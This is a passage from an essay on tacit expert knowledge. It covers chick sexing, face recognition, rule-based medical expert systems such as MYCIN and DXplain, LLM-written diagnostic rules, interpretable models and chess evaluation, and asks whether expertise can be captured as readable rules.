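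Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals, who at their best had averaged 960 chicks an hour with 99.4% accuracy. They had needed about two and a half months to reach 95%, and between two and six years to reach their peak. The last few percent mattered a lot. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so on a thousand chicks, someone with 99% accuracy would earn $6.40 and someone with 95% would owe $8.

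Many sexers say they don't know which cues they use. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Psychologists took an interest because people learn the skill yet can't observe themselves using it. For philosophers, it raised the question of whether someone who is reliably right without reasons has knowledge. Chick sexing became a standard example of tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" and gives the example of recognising a familiar face among a million.

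Polanyi's remark is about what the person with the knowledge can say. Someone else might still write the skill down by watching that person work, and somebody tried to do this for chick sexing.

### Where to look and what to look for

The perception psychologist Irving Biederman puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a page of 18 photographs of chicks' vents. He couldn't work out how the males differed from the females, and almost none of the colleagues he asked could either. Then a newspaper profile led him and Margaret Shiffrar to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered for telling the chick's sex.

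Once they knew where to look, they could see that the male's bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or curves inwards. They drew the shapes and showed them to Carlson, who agreed that they distinguished the sexes. Some of the other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the experts could partly describe the difference. But an outsider had to turn Carlson's circles into a rule. Like the people choosing homes, Carlson could recognise a description of what he did when someone else supplied it.

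Biederman and Shiffrar then wrote a one-page instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. They told readers to find the two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above. A male's bead looks round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. A female's looks either pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, or flattish. They included sketches of these shapes and added that the male's bead is usually larger.

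To test it, they asked 36 students and staff with no experience to judge the 18 photographs, telling them that half the chicks were male. About half of these novices then read the sheet and judged the photographs again in a different order. The others judged them again without reading it. None of the novices learned how well they had done before the second attempt. The five professionals judged the same photographs.

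| | Accuracy on the 18 photographs | Accuracy weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who didn't get the sheet went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look by itself didn't help.

After a minute's reading, beginners did better than people who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, but the comparison is unfair to the professionals. The photographs came from a poultry scientist who wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types. Only four of the 18 showed the types that make up about 60% of ordinary chicks, and the professionals got all four right. None of the professionals had seen photographs of chicks' vents before. They also couldn't vary the pressure of their fingers and watch how the bead changes, as they can with a live chick.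 In one photograph, a hollow female bead looks as if it bulges, and all five professionals called it male.

So the professionals' 72% is a poor measure of their skill. The novices scored 84%, but they never handled a chick or worked at anything like 960 an hour, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that they would match professionals in a hatchery. The samples were small, and the novices who read the sheet came from a different university from those who didn't, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain an improvement of more than 23 points. A few sentences and sketches evidently conveyed a good deal of the visual part of a skill that was supposed to be impossible to describe.

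The rule doesn't break down the step "see whether it's round", but people can already do that. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that this step is especially good for a rule because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas apparent lengths and degrees of curvature change with the viewpoint. They give a similar rule for seven tanks, which is that a tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact if the back of its turret is completely curved, with no notches.

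### Whether the experts use this rule

Biederman and Shiffrar's best evidence on the process question is the pattern of mistakes. Before instruction, novices' mistakes on the photographs correlated only weakly with professionals' (0.21). After instruction, the two groups tended to miss the same photographs (0.82). This would be a strange coincidence if the professionals had been using something completely unrelated to the shape of the bead.

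But that doesn't show they were applying the rule on the sheet. The professionals said they looked at the bead and matched it to "types" they had learned. One put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. A photograph in which a female's bead seems to bulge would mislead someone comparing it with remembered males just as much as someone checking for bulges.

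Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers probably do both, and need the types for the rare chicks whose beads don't show a clear shape. On this view, the rule covers most chicks, and sexers spend their years of practice learning the exceptions. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could speed up this learning. If so, someone could write down more of the skill, but as a long catalogue instead of a one-minute rule.

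Horsey argues that expert sexers rely on separate features they can't report, even if they feel they "just see" the answer. Horsey compares this with reading, where practised readers have the impression of taking in whole words at a glance. In experiments by Van Orden, people asked whether a word named a flower often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They had evidently turned the letters into sounds without noticing. On Horsey's account, training directs sexers' attention to the right place, and they then learn the features unconsciously.

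Armengol-Urpi, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement*, studied this kind of attention directly. According to MIT's *How some skills become second nature*, 30 volunteers learned by trial and error to sort over 120 images into two groups. Each image had a shape on either side, but only one side mattered. As the volunteers improved, their gaze and brain activity shifted to that side, yet they maintained that they were looking at the whole image. When the researchers showed them maps of where they had looked, they became more accurate. Some of that gain may have come from further practice, but the maps, like Carlson's circles, showed where a skilled person looks, which the volunteers couldn't have marked themselves.

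### How people learned it

In a popular version of the story, the skill is taught without instruction sheets. Eagleman (2011), in *The mystery of expertise*, writes that nobody could explain how the Japanese experts sexed chicks. In his account, the master stood over the apprentice and said yes or no to each chick, and after some weeks the apprentice could do it too, without knowing how.

The method's inventors could state the anatomical difference it was based on. According to Oregon State University's *Sexing chicks*, Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono developed it at a Japanese experiment station in 1924, after finding that male chicks have a slight bump on the vent. Ten years later it reached Canada, along with an illustrated textbook. In *Chick Sexing*, Beeson (1934) reported that poultry farmers kept writing to ask whether the method required an extra sense that only a few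 Japanese people had. Beeson told readers "There is no mystery to it," having studied the textbook alongside live chicks and got about 80% right after two weeks of occasional practice.

Students on a two-week course in British Columbia also reached about 80% accuracy, though nobody tested their speed, according to Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934). The Japanese experts working in Canada at the time sorted 5,000 chicks a day with 97% to 100% accuracy.

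A crude rule could account for the beginners' 80%. Beeson says that about 40% of females still have a visible bump when they hatch. If every male has one, then "a bump means male" is right for all the males and 60% of the females, or 80% of an evenly mixed batch. *Chicken sexing*, from the Australian television programme Burke's Backyard, puts the share of females with a bump at only 15%, which would make the same rule right 92.5% of the time. The two sources may disagree about how small a bump counts. On either figure, a sexer using only this rule would lose money at the hatchery that charged 35 cents per mistake, and would have to learn to tell the females with bumps from the males.

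Eagleman's version does have some basis. None of Biederman and Shiffrar's five professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams during training. They had sorted live birds while experts checked the results, much as in the story. But Horsey describes training in which teachers pointed out the distinguishing features and discussed confusing examples. The amount of verbal instruction therefore varied, and the success of people who received little doesn't show that more would have been useless to them.

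Beeson insisted that it was impossible to learn chick sexing from the book alone, but he thought it just as unreasonable to try without it. A beginner first had to spend hours learning to open the vent without suffocating the chick, because there was nothing to see until the vent was open. Japanese sexers called this learning "to see with your fingers". The instruction sheet left out this part of the skill because it started from a photograph.

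### When describing a face gets in the way

Polanyi's own example, recognising a face, is harder to deal with than chick sexing. A description of a face seldom lets anyone else pick it out of a crowd, and giving one can make the describer worse at recognising the face. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported this effect in 1990 and called it *verbal overshadowing*. They showed people a video of a bank robbery, then asked some to describe the robber and gave the others an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

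Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. Participants watched the 44-second video and spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. They also did a crossword for 20 minutes, then tried to find the robber among eight faces. By mistake, the instructions put the crossword after the description instead of before it. After a laboratory noticed the error, 22 of the teams ran a second experiment in the intended order.

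| When people described the robber | Fall in correct identifications, 1990 | Fall in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, well before the line-up | 22 points | 4.0 points | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| After a 20-minute delay, just before the line-up | 25 points | 16.3 points | 12.1 to 20.5 |

The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. It's less clear that describing the robber damages people's memory of him. When the describers failed to pick the robber, they were less likely than the others to accuse someone else and more likely to say he wasn't there. Describing him may just have made them more cautious. In *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes point out that the line-ups in both the original study and the replication always contained the robber. More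 cautious witnesses would also accuse fewer innocent people, but testing that requires line-ups without the robber.

The novice sexers were told where to look and then looked for themselves, whereas the witnesses had to describe a whole face from memory. A description such as "dark hair and a big nose" may be true of the robber and of three other men in the line-up. Asking experts to describe a visual skill in full is therefore risky, because they may leave out what they go by, and describing it could even disturb their next few judgements. It would be safer to record their judgements first and then ask them to draw circles on a photograph, as Biederman and Shiffrar did.

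### A correct rule can be too long to follow

A correct written rule won't necessarily help the people who read it. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had a program learn how to win noughts and crosses and express its strategy as logical rules, which they then taught to people. To stop participants relying on old habits, they disguised the game as a contest for nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

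The rules use the idea of a *pair*, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is still free. In terms of ordinary noughts and crosses, they say:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it you can use the two-move rule.

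The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, but half also saw explanations based on the rules, in words and pictures. On a second test, the explanation of the two-move rule helped (p = 0.028), while the explanation of the one-move rule made no measurable difference. People who saw the explanation of the three-move rule did worse (p = 0.005), even though the rule is correct.

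Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps only within a *cognitive window*, meaning that it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than working out the answer without it. "Complete a line" saves no effort, because anyone looking for a winning move already does that. The two-move rule saves a lot, because players can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. The three-move rule would save effort too, but it has seven parts when written out in full, and people seem to have learned only some of them. When participants had to explain their moves in writing, nobody gave a good explanation of a three-move win.

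The evidence for the exact limits is thin. Ai and colleagues used written answers from the same set of experiments to estimate how many parts people could manage, so the limits fit the results partly because they were derived from them. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, perhaps because many participants already played well. People also had only a short session to learn the rules, and might have mastered the longest rule with more time.

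The chick-sexing sheet seems to fall well inside such a window. It gave novices two steps, finding the bead and judging its shape, in place of a search at which Biederman had failed for almost twenty years. A catalogue of a thousand types would fall outside the window for a first-time reader, even if each entry were as clear as the watermelon.

A single rule for noughts and crosses was too much for people who had just studied it, so a pile of heuristics like Skalse's may become too big for a person to work through sooner than one might expect.

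## Medical diagnosis: experts' reasoning written as rules

A computer can sometimes check a set of rules that is too long for a person to work through. The main example in Skalse's *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* is an LLM that gives medical advice. It might recommend homeopathy in response to some unusual prompt, and nobody can try every prompt. If the LLM instead wrote an *expert system*, a program that applies experts' knowledge as explicit rules, people might be able to verify by computer that no input leads to homeopathy. In 2023, Skalse was fairly sure that GPT-4 could write a decent medical expert system with a little direction.

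Checking that a rule-based program never recommends homeopathy is easy. If every recommendation comes from the "then" part of a rule, someone can search those parts for homeopathy without understanding the rules. But a neural network that can only choose from a fixed list of antibiotics would pass the same check, however opaque it is. Showing that a program never recommends the *wrong* antibiotic is much harder, because that depends on how the rules work together and on which antibiotic is right. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University tried to write by hand the rules for choosing antibiotics.

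### How MYCIN reached its advice

Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. The researchers got the rules from interviews with specialists and added information from journals and hospital records. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) give a short example of a rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is round and gram-negative (meaning it doesn't hold a certain purple dye), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*.

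MYCIN applied its rules by *backward chaining*, which means starting from the question and working back to the facts. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity. Each condition in those rules became a new question, and MYCIN looked for other rules that could answer it. When it had no rule for a question, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

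A doctor who couldn't see the point of a question from MYCIN could type WHY. In one session, one question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed the rule MYCIN was trying to apply, which would point to a certain family of bacteria if the answer was no. Typing WHY again showed that MYCIN needed the family to identify the organism. The command HOW showed where MYCIN had got a fact. For the dye test result, it displayed "You said so," because the doctor had entered that result.

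These reports were accurate because MYCIN kept a record of the rules it had used, whereas the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings had no such record. But Scott and colleagues only needed MYCIN to reach similar answers to a doctor's from similar knowledge, not to think like one. The program is therefore evidence about whether understandable procedures can reach a doctor's conclusions, but it leaves open whether doctors reason that way.

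The *Neisseria* rule also carries the number 0.8. This is a *certainty factor*, a measure of how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x).

Suppose one rule supports *Neisseria* with 0.6 and another with 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap:

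0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1. But the formula treats the rules as separate pieces of evidence, so if both apply because of the same fact, such as a weakened immune system, the program counts that fact twice.

### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student recommended treatments from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatments the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 recommendations, without knowing who had made them or that some came from a computer program.

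| | Share of ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

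MYCIN got the most acceptable ratings, 52 out of 80, but the best faculty specialist got 50. The differences among all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but this could be largely due to the student's low score. So the study suggests that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task, not that it was better. The study also used only ten cases, and someone had already examined each patient and decided what to put in the summary. Within those limits, the answer to the existence question is yes, because a set of readable rules could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists could.

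### What the rules left out

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, tried to use the rules to teach medical students. This was much harder than he expected, given that the rules came from experts and students could read them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains why. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone can follow this rule, and MYCIN could display it and show where it fitted into the search. But MYCIN couldn't justify the rule, because it contained no record that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

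The reason for a rule matters when a case is unusual. If a child may die of an infection, a doctor who knows that the rule exists to protect teeth can decide to break it, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

Physicians could cite a rule to justify a prescription, but when Clancey's group asked them to justify the rules they believed and followed, they too very often couldn't, or they offered slow and tentative rationalisations. MYCIN did well without the reasons, which suggests that lacking them isn't fatal to Skalse's argument. Some of the reasons doctors did give were wrong. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a correct rule.

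MYCIN's rules also did not state its strategy for asking questions. One rule linked alcoholism to certain bacteria in patients over 17. The age condition was there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, although it looks like a medical fact about who gets these bacteria. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. The reason it asked about alcoholism before steroids was that rule 535 came before rule 543.

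Even the certainty factors were ambiguous. According to Clancey, those in rules about causes generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. A reader could therefore do the arithmetic correctly without knowing whether a factor of 0.4 meant that an organism was fairly likely, or that it was unlikely but too dangerous to ignore.

Ten years later, Clancey (1993) took a more modest view of the missing explanations in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He thought they would have helped people see why someone had written a rule and improve it, but wouldn't have proved the rule correct.

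### Whether labour was the obstacle

MYCIN's developers wrote early on that infectious disease experts could easily correct its knowledge (Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues, 1976). But when Clancey and a colleague reorganised the rules to make the strategy explicit, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the rules were for. Some concepts had changed meaning. "Significant", for example, had come to mean both that there was evidence of infection and that the sample wasn't contaminated. Clancey also warned that a more orderly system would demand more of experts, who would have to classify their knowledge as well as state it.

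DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, best shows the scale of this work. It covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points connecting them. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, tested it on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in its top 25 in 72% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 58% for Gemini 1.5. These differences weren't statistically significant, and the study came from DXplain's own laboratory. Both LLMs date from early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

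DXplain's mistakes are more informative. It missed one diagnosis partly because the disease's profile lacked a finding. It missed a torn aorta because it gave too much weight to the three-week duration of the patient's chest pain. The developers could trace both mistakes to particular entries, which is an advantage of a readable system. But they found these errors only after the program had failed, and few people would be willing to check the other few hundred thousand entries.

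In the discussion under *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, one commenter suspected that intelligence might not fit into readable rules at all. They described intelligence as "extremely detailed, messy, and highly heuristic", and said that every known example comes from brains or deep learning, none from expert systems. The commenter who expected edge cases to break hand-written rules added that transparency would help people understand a failure afterwards, but wouldn't make the rules more robust. Skalse, who saw labour as the bigger obstacle, agreed that intelligence is probably messy to some extent, but thought it unclear how messy, and was willing to give up some performance for transparency.

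MYCIN is a counterexample to the claim that no expert system has shown intelligent behaviour, if treating meningitis counts. But Clancey also describes an edge case of the kind the other commenter had in mind. Meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from the San Joaquin Valley, once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Doctors would normally expect such patients to have travelled to the valley, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. Someone could have added a rule about wind, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. A doctor who knows how people catch the disease can work out the cause when such a case appears. A readable program could also contain a model of how infections spread, but it would be a different kind of program from a longer list of associations between symptoms and organisms.

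### When language models write the rules

LLMs make it possible to test the labour explanation. Gemou and Lamprou (2025), in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*, had an LLM translate medical literature into logical rules, and a separate program used the rules to make diagnoses. The program was right 95% to 100% of the time, though only on a few selected diseases.

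In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) gave two LLMs data on about 240 patients and asked each, once, for a compact set of rules for predicting heart disease. On 61 other patients, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rules were right 80.3% of the time and GPT-4o's 70.5%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is hard to read, was right 90.2% of the time, and a single decision tree 86.9%.

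The difference between Claude's rules and the single tree is only four patients. The comparison may also be unfair, because the study describes a single test group, but its published figures imply that 33 patients had heart disease in the group used to test the rules and only 29 in the group used to test the other models. An LLM that gets one attempt with no revision also hardly represents the fleet of programmers Skalse had in mind.

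GPT-4o's rules classify some patients who get chest pain during exercise as *not* having heart disease, along with some who have a large abnormal change in their heart tracing. Doctors normally treat both as warning signs. The labels in the data were most likely reversed, so that "1" meant healthy. The LLMs were unlikely to flag this because the prompt told them not to use outside medical knowledge. The scores don't reveal the problem either, because reversed labels wouldn't lower any model's accuracy on test patients whose labels were also reversed. A cardiologist could quickly spot it by reading the rules.

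In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the LLM did much more. It received statistics about the patients, added its own medical knowledge, and wrote a program of explicit rules. It was then given the cases the program got wrong and revised the rules repeatedly. Ordinary software picked the version that did best on a separate group of patients. The table shows the accuracy of the final programs on critical care data, where guessing would be right half the time. XGBoost is an opaque combination of decision trees. An *explainable boosting machine* fits a curve for each measurement, and sometimes a surface for a pair of them, and adds up the values. Each curve shows people how a measurement, such as age, affects the prediction.

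| Patients used to build the model | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by the LLM | 64.1% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| XGBoost | 51.9% | 69.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

With only ten patients to learn from, the LLM's rules did best, presumably because the LLM's training data included some medicine. But the rules hardly improved with more than 100 patients, and the other two models overtook them. The gap was wider for predicting depression from blood measurements. With 3,000 patients, the LLM's rules were right 56.1% of the time, and the best opaque model 68.8%.

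Xu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the F1 score, on which the rules look better. F1 rewards programs for finding people who are ill, but not for recognising people who are healthy. In these tests, the rules for depression scored 0.621, which is lower than the 0.667 a program would score by calling everybody ill.

So cheap labour didn't close the gap here. But readability can't have caused most of it, since the explainable boosting machine stayed close to XGBoost on the critical care data. Software fitted its curves directly to patient records, without anyone explaining their thinking. That supports the claim that an understandable procedure exists for this kind of prediction, but it doesn't support inferring this from what experts can explain.

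Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) divide the work differently in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*. An LLM proposes possible rules, and ordinary software tests them on patient data and selects a few for a checklist in which each item is worth one point. Doctors already use checklists like this at the bedside, but building and updating them by hand is laborious. On eight prediction tasks, the new checklists ranked patients by risk about as well as more complicated readable models did. On two more tasks, they did better than the scores in established guidelines. So labour may well have been an important obstacle for short checklists.

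One of the checklists estimates the risk of death from cystic fibrosis. It gives a point for lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, another for 30% or below, one for a steep decline, and one for long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% also meets the 50% condition, so they are at high risk on that measurement alone. A reader can work this out because the checklist has only four lines, and it would be easy to miss in a much longer one.

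### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people give up on readable models too easily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. When the data consist of meaningful facts about each case, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones.

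Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Three rules are about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are also less vulnerable to typing errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). But equal accuracy doesn't show that the three rules capture everything worth knowing. COMPAS may be poor, or perhaps nobody can predict arrests well from this sort of information.

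Rudin also objects to keeping an opaque model and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are. People's explanations of their own decisions would often fail to match how they decided, too, which is a reason to prefer a written procedure to an expert's account of how they reason.

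Reading a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when interpreting the results revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The heart disease rules could have been useful in the same way.

Rudin admits several limits to this argument. No single definition of "interpretable" suits every field, and companies can make more money from a secret model than from three rules that anyone can copy. Deep learning performs much better than other methods on images, and it is much harder to say what a readable image model would be, though Rudin thinks researchers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

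The condition about meaningful facts is especially important in medicine, because someone has to get those facts from a patient or a page of notes. In the DXplain study, three doctors read each case and marked the clinical findings. In a sample of the cases, all three marked 91% of the findings that any of them marked. They agreed far less about which findings were relevant to the diagnosis. Of the findings that any of them considered relevant, all three chose only 20%, and half were chosen by only one doctor. DXplain didn't need their judgement of relevance. With laboratory results included, it listed the right diagnosis in 26 of the 36 cases when it had all the findings, and in 23 when it had only those that at least two doctors considered relevant. But it couldn't read the notes itself, so people still had to identify the findings and translate them into its vocabulary.

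## Chess: explaining a move and judging a position

A chess program can read the facts it needs from the board without error, whereas in medicine someone has to describe the patient as a list of findings before any rule can apply. If a chess program is hard to understand, the difficulty must lie in what it does with those facts.

The commenter who doubted that a readable program could play chess well thought a strong program would have to reward random-looking features of a position merely because players with such positions tend to win. The only explanation for counting such a feature would be that it works well on average. For the same reason, the commenter doubted that anyone would ever fully interpret a neural network with a rating of 3600, which is far above any human's. Skalse replied that a large collection of simple heuristics is acceptable if each one is intelligible.

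The rule "add a twentieth of a pawn if your a-pawn has moved one square and your opponent still has both knights" meets Skalse's condition because it is clear what to check, but few readers could see how it might help.

Being able to see how a rule might help matters in practice. In masters' games, giving up the queen may well be correlated with winning, because masters seldom do it unless they have already seen a win. A program that gave itself points for losing its queen would play terribly. Anyone who knows chess would spot that mistake, but they couldn't tell whether the a-pawn rule has the same flaw. Programmers can find out by having the program play thousands of games with the rule and thousands without it. The results are much better evidence than a pattern in old games, though they don't explain why the rule works.

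### Reciting a line and judging where it ends

Choosing a chess move involves search and evaluation. *Search* means working through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It nearly always has to stop before the end of the game because the possibilities multiply so quickly. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to play just two moves each. *Evaluation* means judging which side is better off in the positions where the search stops.

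In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, White can use a bishop to take the knight that defends Black's central pawn. A player considering this might give an explanation that anyone with a board can check: "I take the knight and Black takes back with the queen's pawn. Then I could take Black's centre pawn, but the queen would come out and attack my knight and my centre pawn, so I'd have to give the pawn back." (In chess notation, this is 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.Nxe5 Qd4.)

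Whether the position after the first two captures is good for White depends on how a player weighs pawns against bishops. Neither side has won anything, since players count a bishop and a knight as roughly equal. Black now has *doubled pawns*, two on the same file (column), which get in each other's way. But Black also has both bishops, which often work well together, and White has only one. One player will say "I like my pawns" and another "I'd rather have the bishops". Both are reasonable justifications, but neither explains how the player weighed one against the other.

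A hand-written evaluation has to make the weighing explicit. Suppose a program counts the two bishops as worth 0.4 of a pawn. It counts the doubled pawns as costing 0.2 in the middlegame and 0.6 in the endgame, when few pieces are left. Let p be 1 while nearly all the pieces are on the board, and let it fall towards 0 as the players exchange them. White's advantage is then

0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) − 0.4 = 0.2 − 0.4p.

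White starts out 0.2 of a pawn behind, is level when p reaches 0.5, and is ahead after that. A reader can also infer from this formula that White should exchange pieces but keep Black's doubled pawns on the board.

The numbers here are invented, but Stockfish, a program that plays better than any human, used to evaluate positions in a similar way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Stockfish's hand-written evaluation blended middlegame and endgame values according to the phase of the game. Such a formula replaces "I like my pawns" with numbers that anyone can read, but it doesn't explain why the bishops are worth 0.4 and not 0.3.

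### When a sum gets too long to understand

The commenter suggested that LLMs could write a thousand short functions that each detect one feature, such as whether White has both bishops or three pawns in front of the king. Nobody could simulate a program that just adds up the results of a thousand such functions. A reader who spends five seconds on each function would need 83 minutes to evaluate one position, and about 160 years to follow a search of a million positions.

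People rarely need the whole sum, though. They usually want to know why the program prefers one move to another, and any term that is the same after both moves cancels out. The difference between the two scores is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + w₁₀₀₀(a₁₀₀₀ − b₁₀₀₀),

where w₁ is the weight of the first feature, and a₁ and b₁ are its values after the first move and the second. If only five terms differ, the explanation is five lines long, however many terms the program has. If 300 terms differ by a hundredth of a pawn each, some in favour and some against, the reader can still do the addition but will learn almost nothing that helps with the next position. Whether the sum is understandable therefore depends less on its length than on whether a few terms usually decide the result.

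Plain addition is also the easy case. In the Ruy Lopez example, how much the doubled pawns weakened the position depended on how many pieces were left. If any of a thousand terms could change the weight of any other, a reader would have 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to think about. Someone who read only the separate terms could go wrong, as did the reader of Lipton's flu model who looked only at the weight on vaccination. The interactions are much easier to follow if they all go through one quantity, such as the phase of the game.

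### What masters can say about a move

*Thought and Choice in Chess* (De Groot, 1978) analyses think-aloud sessions recorded between 1938 and 1943 with players of different strengths, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. Each player saw an unfamiliar position from a real game, chose a move as if in a tournament, and described their plans and calculations as fully as possible. The masters found better moves, as De Groot had expected, but contrary to his expectations they didn't calculate deeper. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before choosing.

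Masters and weaker players differed in which moves they examined. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports De Groot's finding that masters were very good at thinking of the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones. A protocol can record the lines a master calculates, but it doesn't explain why the master thought of them, just as a player of the Game of 24 couldn't explain why 4 × 6 came to mind.

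*Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated De Groot's experiment with 22 players, half of them grandmasters or international masters. These stronger players searched faster than the weaker ones, and all the players searched much faster than those in earlier studies. The results still supported his overall conclusions.

De Groot had also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner.

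| Pieces placed correctly after five seconds | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Positions from a book of chess puzzles | 81% | 49% | 33% |

When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master didn't just have a better memory. He also wasn't simply remembering famous games, since he scored almost the same on the four puzzle positions he recognised (83%) as on the other five (79%).

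Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, called *chunks*. Someone who can hold five chunks in mind, each with four or five pieces, can remember 20 or more pieces. To find the chunks, they timed the players rebuilding each position and treated pieces put down less than two seconds apart as one chunk. They couldn't rely on asking the players, because this kind of perception is very fast and "probably unavailable to conscious introspection".

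One master is a tiny sample, but *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that other researchers have several times confirmed that masters use larger groups than weaker players. The result for random positions was too strong, since Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled studies from several fields in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* and found that experts keep some advantage even on random material. This fits the idea of chunks quite well, because a few familiar groups will turn up by chance.

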